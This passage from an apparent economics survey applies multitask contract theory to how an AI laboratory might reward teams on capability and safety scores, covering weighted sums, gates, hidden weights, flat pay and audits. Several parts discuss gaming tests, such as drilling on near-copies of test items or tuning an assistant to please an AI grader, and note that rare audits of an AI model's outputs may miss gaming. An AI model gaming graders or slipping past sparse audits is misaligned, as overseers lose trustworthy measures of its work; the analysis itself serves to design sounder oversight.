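where xⱼ is the effort on activity j, αⱼᵢ is the amount that one unit of this effort contributes to score i, and fᵢ is an increasing function with constant or diminishing returns. No α is negative, so no activity lowers a score. There is no noise, and the researcher cares only about the reward.

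Kleinberg and Raghavan consider every rule under which a higher score never lowers pay and there is always at least one score whose increase raises it. This excludes flat pay, which would be useless in their model because the model leaves out the interest or professional pride that made flat pay attractive in Holmström and Milgrom's.

Suppose the designer wants a target split of effort, such as 70 percent on one activity and 30 percent on another. By the theorem, if some rule of this kind makes the target a best response for the researcher, then so does some weighted sum with no negative weights. Other weights can then induce any other split of the same two activities, including all the effort on one of them. Whether a target is achievable depends only on which activities it includes. The size of the budget and the shape of the functions fᵢ affect only the weights needed.

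### Drilling for the test

Kleinberg and Raghavan's example is a student who can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. For the airline team, suppose that drilling means training the assistant on near-copies of the test items, which raises the score without improving the product. Each unit of effort adds the following points:

| Activity | Capability score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Drilling for the capability test | 3 | 0 |
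| Drilling for the safety test | 0 | 3 |
| Sound engineering | 2 | 2 |

Let w be the weight on capability and 1 − w the weight on safety. A unit of capability drilling earns 3w, a unit of safety drilling earns 3(1 − w), and a unit of sound engineering earns 2 whatever the weights. Sound engineering is therefore the best choice for any w from one third to two thirds, even though drilling is the fastest way to raise either score alone. At w = 0.8, capability drilling earns 2.4 per unit, so the team does nothing else.

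The weights work because replacing sound engineering with drilling takes more effort. To give up one unit of engineering and keep both scores where they were, the team needs two thirds of a unit of each kind of drilling, or 1.33 units in total. If sound engineering added only 1.4 to each score, the team could replace a unit of it with 0.47 units of each kind of drilling, 0.93 in total, and use the remaining effort to raise the scores. No weights could prevent this, because the more heavily weighted kind of drilling always adds at least 1.5 to the weighted sum, while engineering would add only 1.4.

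A different formula doesn't help either. If the laboratory pays only on the lower of the two scores, a unit of effort split evenly between the two kinds of drilling adds 1.5 to each, against 1.4 from sound engineering. (This rule falls just outside Kleinberg and Raghavan's definition, since raising one of two equal scores earns nothing, but the team still gains by substituting drilling for sound engineering.) A gate fails for the same reason, provided the team would rather not waste effort. The laboratory has to change the tests. If it replaced the test items often enough that drilling added only 2.5 points, matching a unit of sound engineering would take 1.12 units of drilling, and any capability weight between 0.44 and 0.56 would work.

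Diminishing returns shift the range of weights that work. If the safety score in the original table has begun to level off, so that each further contribution at the target pattern raises it by only a quarter as much as before, the range for the capability weight moves from between one third and two thirds to between one ninth and one third. Equal weights used to work, but they now make some capability drilling worthwhile. A laboratory that keeps its weights fixed while one test approaches its ceiling can therefore lose the behaviour it wanted to reward.

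### The substitution test and its proof

The general test for a single activity j is to find the cheapest replacement for it. Let yₖ be the effort that the researcher puts into activity k after giving up one unit of j. Then

minimise y₁ + y₂ + … + yₘ, subject to α₁ᵢy₁ + … + αₘᵢyₘ ≥ αⱼᵢ for every score i

with no yₖ negative. The minimum, κ, is never above 1, because the researcher can always "replace" the activity with itself. If κ is below 1, the researcher can get scores at least as high with effort to spare, so no rule in the class will make activity j worthwhile. Work that raises no score at all has a κ of 0.

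The harder half of the proof shows that weights exist whenever κ equals 1. The minimisation is a linear program, a problem of optimising a sum subject to limits that are also sums. Every linear program has a companion, its dual, and when both have solutions they have the same best value. Here the companion problem is to choose a price pᵢ, zero or more, for a point on each score, so as to

maximise p₁αⱼ₁ + p₂αⱼ₂ + …, subject to no activity earning more than 1 per unit

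If κ is 1, this maximum is also 1, so there are weights on the scores under which activity j earns 1 per unit and no other activity earns more. Where returns diminish, the designer divides each of these weights by the slope of its score at the target. The total reward is then concave in effort, so a pattern of effort that no small shift can improve is the best overall.

In the drilling example, a weight of one quarter on each score lets sound engineering earn 1 and drilling earn 0.75. If sound engineering adds only 1.4 to each score, the weight on each score can't exceed one third, because drilling would then earn more than 1. At a weight of one third, sound engineering earns 0.93, which equals the effort needed to replace it with drilling.

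For a pattern of several activities, the test compares whole mixtures, and a mixture can fail even when each activity in it passes alone. Suppose a unit of capability work adds 3 to the capability score only, a unit of safety work adds 3 to the safety score only, and a unit of tuning the assistant to please the AI model that grades both tests adds 2 to both. The laboratory can induce capability work alone or safety work alone. It can't induce both, because half a unit of each raises both scores by 1.5, and tuning does the same with only three quarters of a unit. A capability weight above two thirds produces only capability work, a weight below one third produces only safety work, and a weight in between produces only tuning. Two separate teams, each paid on one score, would do both kinds of genuine work. So would one team facing the audit described earlier, since the theorem doesn't cover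 rules that pay less for a higher score.

### Finding weights that suit everyone

A computer can quickly check a given target and find weights for it. Finding the best achievable mixture from a list of acceptable activities is harder. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that this can still be done efficiently when the list is short or when all the activities on it can be induced together, but that in general no efficient method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. In one of their examples, two sets of weights each induce only the wanted activities, but the average of the two makes some unwanted work worthwhile. Averaging two sound proposals is therefore not guaranteed to be safe, though it isn't necessarily dangerous, since the unwanted work in this example takes only about 1 percent of the budget.

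A more serious limitation is that the theorem covers only one researcher, or several with identical abilities. Suppose each unit of effort on sound engineering adds 2 points to both scores for every team. One team can instead add 5 points to its capability score by drilling for capability, or 2.5 to its safety score by drilling for safety. For another team, these two figures are reversed. Both teams pass the substitution test. But the first will choose sound engineering only if the capability weight is between 0.2 and 0.4, and the second only if it is between 0.6 and 0.8, so no common weights work for both.

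### How many scores a guarantee needs

Even when the weights lead the team to the right work, the total can rise while safety falls, because a gain in capability can offset the loss. Kabra, Karzand and colleagues (2024) studied how to prevent this in *Score Design for Multi-Criteria Incentivization*. They started from hospital ratings, where administrators have improved a published score while results on other measures got worse. They want scores to have an improvement property, meaning that if no score falls, no underlying measure falls either.

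A single weighted sum generally can't have this property. If capability, reliability and safety can each change independently, gains in some of them can always hide a small enough fall in another, so the designer needs three scores. Fewer are enough only if the measures are related in some fixed way. For example, if two death rates always rise and fall together, reporting one is enough. But if cutting pneumonia deaths always means using more antibiotics, the designer needs both figures, even though one number would determine both.

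With more measures, it is less obvious how many scores the designer needs. Kabra and colleagues give an example with four measures in which the first and third always add up to the same total as the second and fourth, so only three can vary freely. The designer still needs four scores if no score may fall when every measure improves or stays level. Three are enough if scores may subtract some measures, but then a team can raise two measures, lower none, and see one of its scores fall. More generally, their conditions imply that if subtraction is allowed, the designer needs only as many scores as there are independent directions in which the measures can move, plus one if no change could improve all the measures at once.

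A bonus is a single amount of money, so the laboratory still has to decide how to set it from several scores. It could pay only when no score has fallen. This would protect every measure, but it would also deny a bonus for work that greatly improves safety with a trivial loss of capability.

A weighted sum is enough for a weaker guarantee, which concerns only the outcome the team reaches. An outcome is efficient if no attainable alternative is at least as good on every measure and better on one. A team that maximizes a weighted sum with strictly positive weights reaches an efficient outcome, because any such alternative would have a higher total. A weight of zero can break this, since a team rewarded only for capability has no reason to choose the safer of two equally capable systems. Efficiency is also only as meaningful as the measures. If sound engineering adds 1.4 points and drilling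 adds 3, a team that only drills is efficient by its scores.

### Trade-offs that curve inward

Maximizing a weighted sum with positive weights always gives an efficient outcome, but some efficient outcomes can't be reached with any weights. Suppose the airline team has three designs to choose from.

| Design | Capability | Safety | Lower score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: makes every payment without asking | 90 | 60 | 60 | 5,400 |
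| B: passes every payment to a person | 60 | 90 | 60 | 5,400 |
| C: asks the passenger to confirm | 74 | 74 | 74 | 5,476 |

All three designs are efficient. With a weight of w on capability, A earns 60 + 30w and B earns 90 − 30w, so one of them always earns at least 75. C earns 74 whatever the weights, so the team never builds it. On a graph of safety against capability, C lies below the straight line from A to B, where the trade-off curve bends inward. Designs with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the highest such line that reaches an available design passes through A or B rather than C.

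A designer looking for a compromise will find the team's behaviour hard to steer. The team stays with B as the capability weight rises from 0 to 0.49. At 0.51 it switches to A, and safety drops by 30 points.

This does not contradict Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem, because their assumptions rule out such a hollow. With divisible effort and no increasing returns, a team that can reach A and B can blend the two kinds of work and score at least 75 on both measures. Hollows appear when each approach takes a lot of effort to set up, or when the designs can't be blended. Even then, the laboratory might run A on half the bookings and B on the other half. It would average 75 on both measures, slightly better than C, so missing C matters only if mixing is impractical or the laboratory cares about something other than the average.

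Paying on the lower score, setting a gate at 70 on safety, or paying on the product of the two scores would each select C. The product ranks designs the same way as an equally weighted sum of the scores' logarithms. Changing the scale of the measures before adding them therefore sometimes lets the designer reach an outcome that a weighted sum of the original scores misses.

### Options the designer doesn't know about

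Kleinberg and Raghavan's designer can list everything the researcher might do. In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) instead assumed that the designer knows only a few of the available actions, has no idea what the others are, and judges each scheme by the worst that could happen. Pay depends on output, meaning value that the designer can observe and keep. The lowest possible output is zero, pay can't be negative, and neither side minds risk.

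Suppose the airline team is known to be capable of a project worth $900,000 on average, at a cost to itself of $100,000 in effort. The laboratory offers one third of the output. The project would leave the team $200,000 better off, so whatever it actually does, perhaps something the laboratory has never imagined, must be worth at least that much to it. The laboratory keeps two dollars for every dollar it pays out, which guarantees it at least $400,000 on average. For a general share s, known output E and known cost c, the guarantee is

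(1 − s)/s × (sE − c)

and it is highest when s is the square root of c/E, which here is one third.

A prize of $300,000 for any output of $600,000 or more would pay the same for the known project. But the team would prefer an effortless shortcut that produced exactly $600,000 slightly more than two times in three and otherwise nothing, which would leave the laboratory with only about $200,000. Carroll proves that no rule has a better guarantee than the best linear one. He takes an arbitrary rule, finds the worst case that the team would accept, and draws a straight line that touches the rule's graph there and stays on or above it elsewhere. Paying according to this line leaves the team at least as well off and makes the guarantee at least as high.

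According to *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018), a linear rule also has the best worst case when the designer knows each action's cost and average output but not the distribution of its results. *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024) extends Carroll's argument to several observed outcomes.

When the designer knows the researcher's options, a linear rule can do worse than other schemes. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) give an example in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*. Moderate effort produces a result worth 1 or 7 with equal probability, and greater effort raises the probability of 7 to 5/6. The best linear rule leaves the designer with 3 on average. Paying only for the better result leaves 3.5 on average, because that result is stronger evidence of greater effort. They also report that the best possible scheme can beat the best linear one by a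 large factor only when the researcher has many actions that differ widely in both the effort they take and their expected value.

Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, show that a designer can improve on Carroll's guarantee, sometimes by an arbitrarily large factor, by drawing the share at random. The rule is linear whichever share is drawn, and the researcher learns the share before starting work, so the scheme is not opaque. Randomizing helps only if the researcher's options don't depend on which share is drawn.

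Carroll's argument depends on paying a share of the designer's own gain. A benchmark score is not such a gain, because if the team finds a way to raise the score without improving the assistant, the extra points are worth nothing to the laboratory. His theorem therefore supports paying in proportion to realised value, as equity roughly does for a whole firm, more than it supports paying on a weighted sum of test results.

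The assumption that output can't fall below zero is equally important. AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of its research agenda, points out that Carroll's result excludes actions such as sabotage that could severely harm the designer, and that this would be a mistake for AI systems. Suppose a free shortcut earns the laboratory $900,000 99% of the time and loses it $100 million the other 1%. A team on a one-third share makes $297,000 on average from the shortcut, compared with $200,000 from the honest project, while the laboratory loses about $406,000 on average. Because the team can't pay back a third of the $100 million, its share doesn't align its interests with the laboratory's when losses are largest.

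The laboratory could make the formal theorem apply by measuring output from the worst case. A one-third share would then pay the team about $33 million for doing nothing. On these figures, the laboratory gets its highest guarantee by offering no share and letting the team stay idle. AISI lists as an open problem how to design the best scheme when reducing the chance of harm also makes the system less useful.

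### Estimating the weights from data

No laboratory knows all the α's in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model. It can, however, change the weights and see what happens. For each of T rounds, suppose it records the weights in a row of a table B, the resulting scores in a row of X, and the eventual value of the work in a column Y. Zuo estimates the value of each task as

(B′X)⁻¹B′Y

This is the formula for the method described earlier. It needs unbiased scores, which a test that the team can game doesn't provide.

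In the quadratic model of the previous section, the same formula gives the best weights, apart from sampling error, even when the scores are biased. This holds if the researcher doesn't mind risk and the designer can adjust fixed pay. The formula works because the optimal weights depend only on the rates at which scores and value respond to the weights, which are MC⁻¹M′ and MC⁻¹b respectively, so the designer doesn't have to separate the effect of effort on scores from the cost of effort.

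Take the earlier case in which the team could do capability work, safety work or tuning to please the shared grader. When the laboratory pays 1 per point for capability alone, the capability score rises by 2, the safety score by 1 and the true value by 1. When it pays for safety alone, the two scores change places and the value again rises by 1. The weights must therefore satisfy

2w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ + 2w₂ = 1

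which gives one third each, as the full model did. The laboratory has found the right weights without knowing that gaming exists. If the team dislikes risk, the designer must also estimate the noise and reduce the weights accordingly.

The practical obstacle is the amount of data needed. The error in Zuo's estimate shrinks in proportion to the square root of d/T, where d is the number of measures and T is the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. One of Zuo's procedures tries random weights for about d√T rounds and then settles on the estimate. With three measures and 10,000 rounds, that means 300 rounds of trials, which might be feasible if each round is a short training run but is not feasible if each round is an annual bonus. Zuo also shows that a second, independent set of scores can replace varied weights when researchers differ enough in their talents, and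 that learning is then much faster. The scores must be unbiased, however, because if the team can game a test, gaming will distort the scores from both runs.

Linear payment rules are easier to learn than more complicated ones. Dütting and colleagues describe a designer who learns by trial how to pay for m possible outcomes. Over S rounds, the cumulative loss from not knowing the best linear share grows roughly as S to the power 2/3. For rules that set a separate payment for each outcome, the loss grows at least as fast as S to the power 1 − 1/(m + 2). With ten outcomes and 1,000 rounds, and ignoring constants, these rates give losses of about 100 and 560. Setting a linear share slightly too high loses the designer only a little, whereas a small error in a more complicated rule can make the researcher switch to a much worse action.

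All these methods describe only how the team behaved under the weights the designer tried. A much larger reward may prompt the team to look for shortcuts that weren't worth finding before.

### Conditions for a weighted sum to do well

Gates and hidden weights are remedies for particular failures on this list.

- Every kind of work that needs a reward raises at least one score, and the team has no cheaper way to reach the same scores. A laboratory can check this by asking a separate group to raise the scores as cheaply as possible without doing the intended work.
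- The team can divide its effort freely, and returns don't increase. If a small change in the weights makes the team switch abruptly from one kind of work to another, the trade-off may curve inward.
- The researchers under the scheme have similar skills and similar shortcuts, or at least some weights suit all of them.
- The designer is willing to accept a loss on one measure in exchange for a gain on another, at the same rate throughout the likely range of scores.
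- No available action can do more damage than the researcher's pay can reflect.
- The scores have little noise, or the researchers don't mind risk.
- The designer knows how each kind of work affects the scores, or can vary the weights and wait long enough to see the results.

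## Theory of the alternatives: gates, hidden weights, flat pay and inspection

Under a weighted sum, a team can always make up for a loss of safety with a gain in capability. A laboratory that won't accept this exchange can put a gate on safety. Suppose the airline team earns $47,000 for its capability and reliability scores, as under the earlier weights, but only if its measured safety is at least 0.90. The measurement error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03.

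| True safety | Chance of passing | Expected gain from raising safety by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.04% | $40 |
| 0.85 | 5% | $2,000 |
| 0.90 | 50% | $6,100 |
| 0.95 | 95% | $1,200 |
| 0.98 | 99.6% | $120 |

The weighted sum paid $300 for each point of safety at every level. The gate pays a team at the minimum about twenty times as much per point, but it pays less than $300 per point above a true safety of about 0.97. A team at 0.80 also earns little from a small improvement, because it would need a large one to have a real chance of passing. Until then its capability work earns almost nothing either, so the team may give up on both safety and capability.

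More accurate measurement doesn't make a gate reward safety beyond the minimum. If the error falls to 0.01, a team at 0.93 passes 99.9 percent of the time and has almost no reason to go further. The laboratory therefore has to set the minimum at the level it wants. When measurement is noisy, it also has to weigh the risk of passing unsafe teams against the risk of failing safe ones. At a minimum of 0.90, a team whose true safety is 0.87 still passes 16 percent of the time. Raising the minimum to 0.95 cuts this to 0.4 percent, but a team at 0.95 then loses $47,000 half the time because of measurement error, and a risk-averse team will want more fixed pay in return.

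A team can also game a gate by repeating the test. If the team at 0.87 runs the safety test five times and submits the best result, its chance of passing rises from 16 to 58 percent. The laboratory can prevent this by running the test itself, or by fixing the number of runs in advance and averaging the results.

A gate works better than a weighted sum when capability is worth little without a minimum level of safety, safety beyond that minimum adds little value, and the test can reliably separate acceptable systems from unacceptable ones.

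### Paying only for joint success

A gate also makes safety work and capability work each raise the reward for the other. As the team's chance of passing rises from 50 to 95 percent, the expected reward for one more point of capability rises from $250 to $476. MacDonald and Marx (2001), in *Adverse Specialization*, show that a designer needs this kind of link when the tasks compete for the researcher's time but both must be done. In their model, each task succeeds or fails, and only the researcher knows which task they prefer. The best scheme gives large rewards only for success on several tasks.

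Suppose the airline team has one unit of effort, and its chance of success at each task equals the share of effort it spends on that task. If the laboratory pays $50,000 for each success, the team earns $50,000 on average however it divides its time, so even a slight preference for capability work will lead it to do nothing else. If the laboratory instead pays $200,000 when both tasks succeed and nothing otherwise, average pay is $200,000 × x(1 − x), where x is the share of effort spent on capability. This is highest when x is 0.5. A team that values full-time capability work as much as an extra $1,000 will raise x only to 0.5025. It still earns $50,000 on average, but is paid in only one year out of four.

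MacDonald and Marx also find that the best scheme is typically non-monotone, meaning that a better result can earn less. For example, a team that succeeds only on capability may be paid less than one that fails on both tasks, because its result suggests that it neglected safety. Such a rule is hard to enforce if researchers can hide results, because a team whose safety project was failing would hide its success on capability.

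### One bar or a capped sum

Many laboratories have a fixed bonus pool and more tasks than it can easily cover. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for an instructor whose grades have an upper limit. The model also fits a laboratory that asks a team to check a list of suspected flaws, each equally likely to be real or a false alarm. Suppose checking a suspected flaw takes effort worth $10,000 to the team and has a 50% chance of revealing whether the flaw is real. The laboratory can't watch the team work, but it eventually learns which flaws were real.

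The cheapest way to get one flaw checked is to pay $40,000 for a right answer, $20,000 for "don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. A team that guesses without doing the work earns $20,000 on average. A team that does the work earns $30,000 on average, but its effort costs $10,000, which also leaves it with $20,000. If the laboratory paid less, guessing would be more attractive than working. With a pool of $100,000, the laboratory can have only two flaws checked this way, but it could have ten checked if it could observe effort.

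Hartline and colleagues propose two simple ways to get more from the pool. The designer can add up separate payments and cap the total at the limit, or pay the full amount if the answers together pass a threshold and nothing otherwise. The capped sum works well when the total is predictable, for instance because the team will settle many of the questions, while the threshold works well when the total varies widely. The better of the two always achieves at least a fixed fraction of the best possible value, however many tasks there are. Finding the exact optimum is computationally intractable in general.

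The designer should favour tasks with a high ratio of value to cost when using the capped sum, but tasks with a high ratio of value to the probability that the work settles the question when using the bar. These guarantees also hold when the team takes the tasks one at a time and uses what it learns to decide what to do next, but the main results assume that a check reveals either the whole truth or nothing.

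### Why published weights fail when the team knows more

Gates and joint bonuses work even if researchers know every detail of the rule. Ederer and colleagues instead study leaving researchers uncertain about the weights, which addresses a problem that arises when only the team knows which task it finds easier.

Suppose a team finds each hour on the harder task 1.25 times as burdensome as an hour on the easier one, and that otherwise the tasks are perfect substitutes. The team will work on both only if the harder task pays exactly 1.25 times as much. If the laboratory doesn't know which task is harder, it might offer each team a choice of two contracts.

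- Contract A pays 1 per unit of capability and 1.25 per unit of safety. The laboratory designs it for teams that find capability easier.
- Contract B pays 1.25 per unit of capability and 1 per unit of safety. The laboratory designs it for teams that find safety easier.

After the cost of its effort, a team that finds capability easier gains 0.50 from contract A, or 0.78 from contract B if it works only on capability. The laboratory could persuade it to take A by making the fixed payment in A at least 0.28 higher than in B. But teams that find safety easier will take B only if the fixed payment in B is at least 0.28 higher than in A, and the laboratory can't do both.

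Changing the size of the weights doesn't help, because each contract is always worth more to the team it was not designed for. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published weighted sums can get both kinds of team to work on both tasks. The result holds even if teams find one task only slightly harder than the other, so the designer's best payoff drops abruptly as soon as teams have any private preference between the tasks.

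### How a random choice balances effort

Their solution draws one of two weightings at random. One pays β per unit of capability and kβ per unit of safety, and the other swaps these payments. The team knows both weightings and that each has a probability of one half, but it chooses its work before learning the result of the draw. A team that works only on capability risks much lower pay if the draw favours safety, and it can insure itself by working on both.

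For a team that does some of each task, the gap between its effort on the easier task and its effort on the harder one is

ln[(λ − k)/(1 − kλ)] / [rβ(1 − k)]

where λ is the ratio of costs, here 1.25, and r is the strength of the team's dislike of risk. The gap shrinks as the team becomes more risk averse or as the two weightings become more different. The scheme needs k below 1/λ, because otherwise the easier task is at least as good a choice under both weightings.

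Suppose the laboratory pays 0.75 per unit for one score and nothing for the other. A team with r = 4 puts 0.19 units of effort into the easier task and 0.12 into the harder one. A team with r = 1 puts in 0.31 and 0.02, and a team with r below about 0.9 ignores the harder task.

The benefit of the random draw can be modest. Suppose r is 4, each score has independent noise with variance 0.02, and the laboratory values the smaller of the two efforts twice as much as the larger. Its best payoff from the random draw is about 0.060, compared with 0.054 from the best published menu. If it knew which task each team found easier, it could get 0.082.

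Four conditions favour the random draw:

- The team's preference between the tasks is weak, so it doesn't need much reason to balance them.
- The team strongly dislikes risk.
- The designer needs both kinds of work, so balance is valuable.
- Errors in the scores are small or highly correlated. When errors are large and independent, paying on both scores lets them partly cancel out, and a scheme that rests mostly on one score loses this benefit.

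### The costs of hiding the weights

Drawing the weights at random exposes the team to extra risk, and the laboratory has to compensate the team for bearing it. Some contract with published weights can always produce the same total effort, weighted by how hard the team finds each task, with less risk. Publishing the weights is therefore better if the laboratory already knows which task the team finds easier, if the team isn't risk averse enough to balance its work, or if the laboratory cares too little about balance to justify steering the team away from the task it prefers.

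Ederer and colleagues compare the draw only with published weighted sums. In principle, a published nonlinear formula could give the team the same incentives at a lower cost. They set such formulas aside because these are complicated to describe and hard to understand. Paying only for joint success is also a nonlinear rule, but it is simple.

In MacDonald and Marx's setting, where each of two tasks either succeeds or fails, choosing the rewarded task at random would not balance effort between them. If the laboratory pays a fixed bonus for success on the chosen task, the team's chance of a bonus is the average of its chances of success on the two tasks. Raising the chance of success by one percentage point is therefore worth the same on either task, however much the team dislikes risk.

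A random draw also has no balancing effect on a researcher who cares only about average pay, because rewarding one randomly chosen item is then the same as rewarding the average of all the items. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) applies this reasoning to peer grading and finds that checking one submission at random is very far from optimal in its model. The same concern applies to AI systems, because training usually aims to raise average reward. Drawing the weights at random should, on average, push a model in the same direction as using their average.

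Kleinberg and Raghavan object to secret rules because they leak. If a laboratory uses the same two hidden weights every year, a team that knows its scores can usually work out the weights from two bonuses. Ederer and colleagues' scheme is less vulnerable because only the result of the draw has to stay unknown, and the draw can be held after the work is over. The designer still has to avoid hinting at which way the draw will go.

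A manager can also choose between the two weightings after seeing the scores. One who wants to save money will pick the cheaper weighting, which puts the larger weight on the lower score. This gives the team another reason to balance its work, and Ederer and colleagues found that it leaves the designer at least as well off as a random draw. With many tests, the laboratory can reward a random subset, which also saves on testing. The subset should be smaller when balance matters more.

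### Flat pay and hiring for motivation

If the team's private interests are the problem, the laboratory can choose people whose interests suit the job. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, flat pay works only if people do the unrewarded work anyway. The usual advice is therefore to hire people who share the organisation's aims and give them weak incentives.

Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, argue that it can be better to hire people who care more about the badly measured task than the organisation does, and then to reward them strongly on the well-measured one. Their model concerns a manager who divides a fixed resource between two uses. For a laboratory, this could be a head of research who divides compute between capability and safety experiments and knows better than the board which experiments are promising. A bonus encourages the manager to act on that knowledge, but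 it also pulls compute towards whatever the measures reward. On average, the share going to capability is

the manager's preferred share + (b₁ − b₂)/c

where b₁ and b₂ are the weights on the capability and safety measures, and c is the strength of the manager's dislike of departing from their own preference. The laboratory can offset the pull of a large b₁ by hiring someone whose preferred share is lower.

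Suppose the capability measure tracks value perfectly, the safety measure varies just as much but is unrelated to value, and c is 1. Departures from the ideal division cost the laboratory three times as much as they cost the manager, and the underlying standard deviations are all 0.5. If the laboratory must hire someone who shares its preferences, the best weights are 0.14 on capability and 0.11 on safety. The safety payment adds no useful information and only counteracts the pull of the capability bonus. If the laboratory can choose whom to hire, it should pick someone whose preferred capability share is 8 percentage points below its own and set the weights at 0.17 and 0.08. This makes the gain over flat pay 20 percent larger.

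An aligned manager is better when the manager has no private knowledge, or when the measures are all useless or all perfect. Better safety measurement should therefore reduce the demand for managers with a strong safety bias. Chaigneau and Sahuguet also predict that biased managers will be expensive, because firms with poor measures compete for them and because the job requires choices they dislike. Their model assumes that the firm can tell what candidates care about, but an applicant for a well-paid safety job has an obvious reason to exaggerate their concern for safety.

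They assume that one person has to make the whole decision. An organisation that can divide the work can follow Canice Prendergast's approach from 2007 and 2008, which Chaigneau and Sahuguet summarise as matching people with different biases to different tasks. In tax enforcement, for instance, the government's interests conflict with the taxpayer's, so it should hire officials biased against taxpayers. Similarly, a laboratory might give safety testing to people who want to find flaws, and capability work to others.

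The closest equivalent for an AI system is how far it has already absorbed the designer's aims, which Wang and Huang's model includes.

### Rewarding results discourages risky research

Flat pay also protects researchers whose projects may fail for good reasons. Gross and Bergstrom (2023), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, model a scientist who chooses both how hard to work and how risky a project to attempt. The scientific community sees only the result, so it can't tell whether a project failed because the scientist took a worthwhile risk or because they were lazy. Rewards that discourage laziness therefore also discourage risk-taking.

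In their numerical example, effort e and risk r lie between 0 and 1. The probability of a publishable result is √e(1 − r), and the average value of such a result is r√e. Expected scientific output is therefore e × r(1 − r), which peaks at 0.25 with full effort and a risk of one half. Scientists in the example dislike uncertain income and set the rewards for their own community. The rules that suit them best produce an output of about 0.174, 30 percent below the maximum, because scientists choose safer projects and put in less effort.

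A planner who cared mainly about progress could restore the full 0.25 by paying much more for major discoveries, but the scientists would be worse off. If the community could observe both effort and risk, it would pay every scientist who did the agreed work a flat 0.25, whether or not the project succeeded. It would then get the full output, and the scientists would be better off than under any scheme that pays for results. Observing effort alone would remove the bias against risk, because the community could then insure scientists against failure.

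This makes flat pay more attractive for ambitious safety research when managers understand the work well enough to tell an unlucky project from a neglected one. The case for flat pay is much weaker for outside grantees whom the funder hardly sees. Gross and Bergstrom's proof that rewards discourage risk covers only a simpler version of their model, where effort affects the chance of publication but not the value of what gets published. The model also assumes identical scientists with one project each, whereas real researchers can combine safe and risky projects.

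### Paying for a second look

If managers can't tell good work from neglect, they can pay someone to find out. Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, in *Clause for Concern*, study a designer who gets a cheap first signal and can buy a more informative one. In their example, a customer gets code from an AI service, compiles it as an almost free first test, and can then pay a programmer to inspect it.

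Suppose careful safety work costs the airline team an extra $2,000, and an inspection costing $1,000 shows for certain whether the team did it. If the laboratory always inspects and pays $2,000 for a good report, it spends $3,000 in total. It could instead inspect one time in ten and pay $20,000 for a good report. The team still expects $2,000 for careful work, but inspections now cost $100 on average, so the average total is $2,100. With one inspection in a hundred and a payment of $200,000, it is $2,010.

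Garbuz and colleagues prove that no best contract exists when inspections cost money and the designer uses them, because making inspections rarer and payments larger always reduces the cost further. They regard the limiting contracts as impractical because such contracts would exceed any real budget and deter anyone even slightly averse to risk.

A best contract exists again under either of two restrictions. The first is that the designer can't commit to how often to inspect, so random inspection is credible only if the designer finds inspecting and not inspecting equally attractive. The second is that inspection can never raise a researcher's pay above what it would be without one.

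In a numerical example, the first signal and the inspection both give only weak evidence of costly work. Under the cheapest contract without random inspection, the designer inspects only after a favourable first signal, and the total cost is 6.6. If inspection can never raise pay, the designer does best to inspect after a favourable signal 62.5 percent of the time, which lowers the total to 6.375. If the designer can't commit to a frequency, the best rate is 52.5 percent and the total is 6.315. Free inspections would reduce the cost only to 6, because most of the expense comes from the weakness of the evidence, which inspecting less often doesn't fix.

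### Penalties and their limits

Large rewards for a good report put a lot of risk on honest researchers, who rarely get them. Penalties avoid this if inspections make no mistakes, because only dishonest researchers pay them. If gaming is worth $10,000 to a team, an audit that always detects it will deter it when

probability of an audit × penalty ≥ $10,000

The penalty must be $20,000 if audits happen half the time, and $1 million if they happen one time in a hundred. A rare but accurate audit can therefore replace a weak test that the laboratory would otherwise have to run all year, and it adds less noise to pay.

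In practice, the laboratory can impose only a limited penalty. If it can only withhold the team's $74,000 bonus, it has to audit at least 14 percent of the time, or 27 percent if an audit detects only half of all gaming. The threat of dismissal increases the maximum penalty, but not for someone who already plans to leave. False alarms also limit penalties. If 2 percent of audits lead to a false accusation, a $1 million penalty is a serious risk for honest teams, and managers may be unwilling to impose it.

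Committing to audits is also difficult. If the threat of audits works, they find nothing, and the laboratory will be tempted to cancel them to save money. Once the team expects this, the threat stops working. Giving an outside evaluator the job and a fixed budget makes the audits harder to cancel.

A laboratory with several teams also has to divide its audits among them. According to Garbuz and colleagues, Fallah and Jordan study one designer who uses payments and a limited inspection budget to make several agents comply with safety requirements. If a laboratory can run two audits a year and chooses at random among ten teams, each team has a 20 percent chance of being audited. The prospect of losing a $74,000 bonus then deters gaming worth up to $14,800. With twenty teams, the limit falls to $7,400. UK AISI is funding Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues to apply this branch of economics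 to the balance between capability and safety in AI systems.

When training an AI system, the designer can make a numerical penalty as large as they like, but it changes the model's behavior only if the model receives it. A person, by contrast, can respond to the threat alone. If the designer audits one output in a thousand, a run of 10,000 outputs will include only about ten audits, and these may miss some kinds of gaming entirely.

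### Combining inspection with a gate

A laboratory can also make a gate more accurate by retesting teams that score near the minimum. Suppose it keeps the minimum at 0.90 and the first test's error at 0.03, but gives a second test, with an error of 0.01, to every team whose first score falls between 0.85 and 0.95, and uses the second score to decide whether those teams pass. A team with a true safety of 0.92 now passes 97 percent of the time instead of 75 percent, and a team at 0.87 passes less than 1 percent of the time instead of 16 percent.

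The combination requires more testing, since about four in five teams at 0.92 need the second test. It also gives teams less reason to go far beyond the minimum, because a team at 0.92 is already almost certain to pass. If the laboratory wants more safety, it can raise the minimum or pay for each point above it.

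## Experiments and field studies with people

Effort substitution, the multitask model's central prediction, is hard to test because researchers have to measure work that the employer can't see. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports such a test in five Chinese factories that made clocks, alarms and GPS devices.

### Output and defects in Chinese factories

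The 126 workers did simple jobs alone, such as packing devices or pressing components into clock modules. Managers counted each worker's output but inspected at most 5 percent of it and kept no record of who had made a faulty item. The experimenters hired inspectors who secretly checked every item and noted who had made it.

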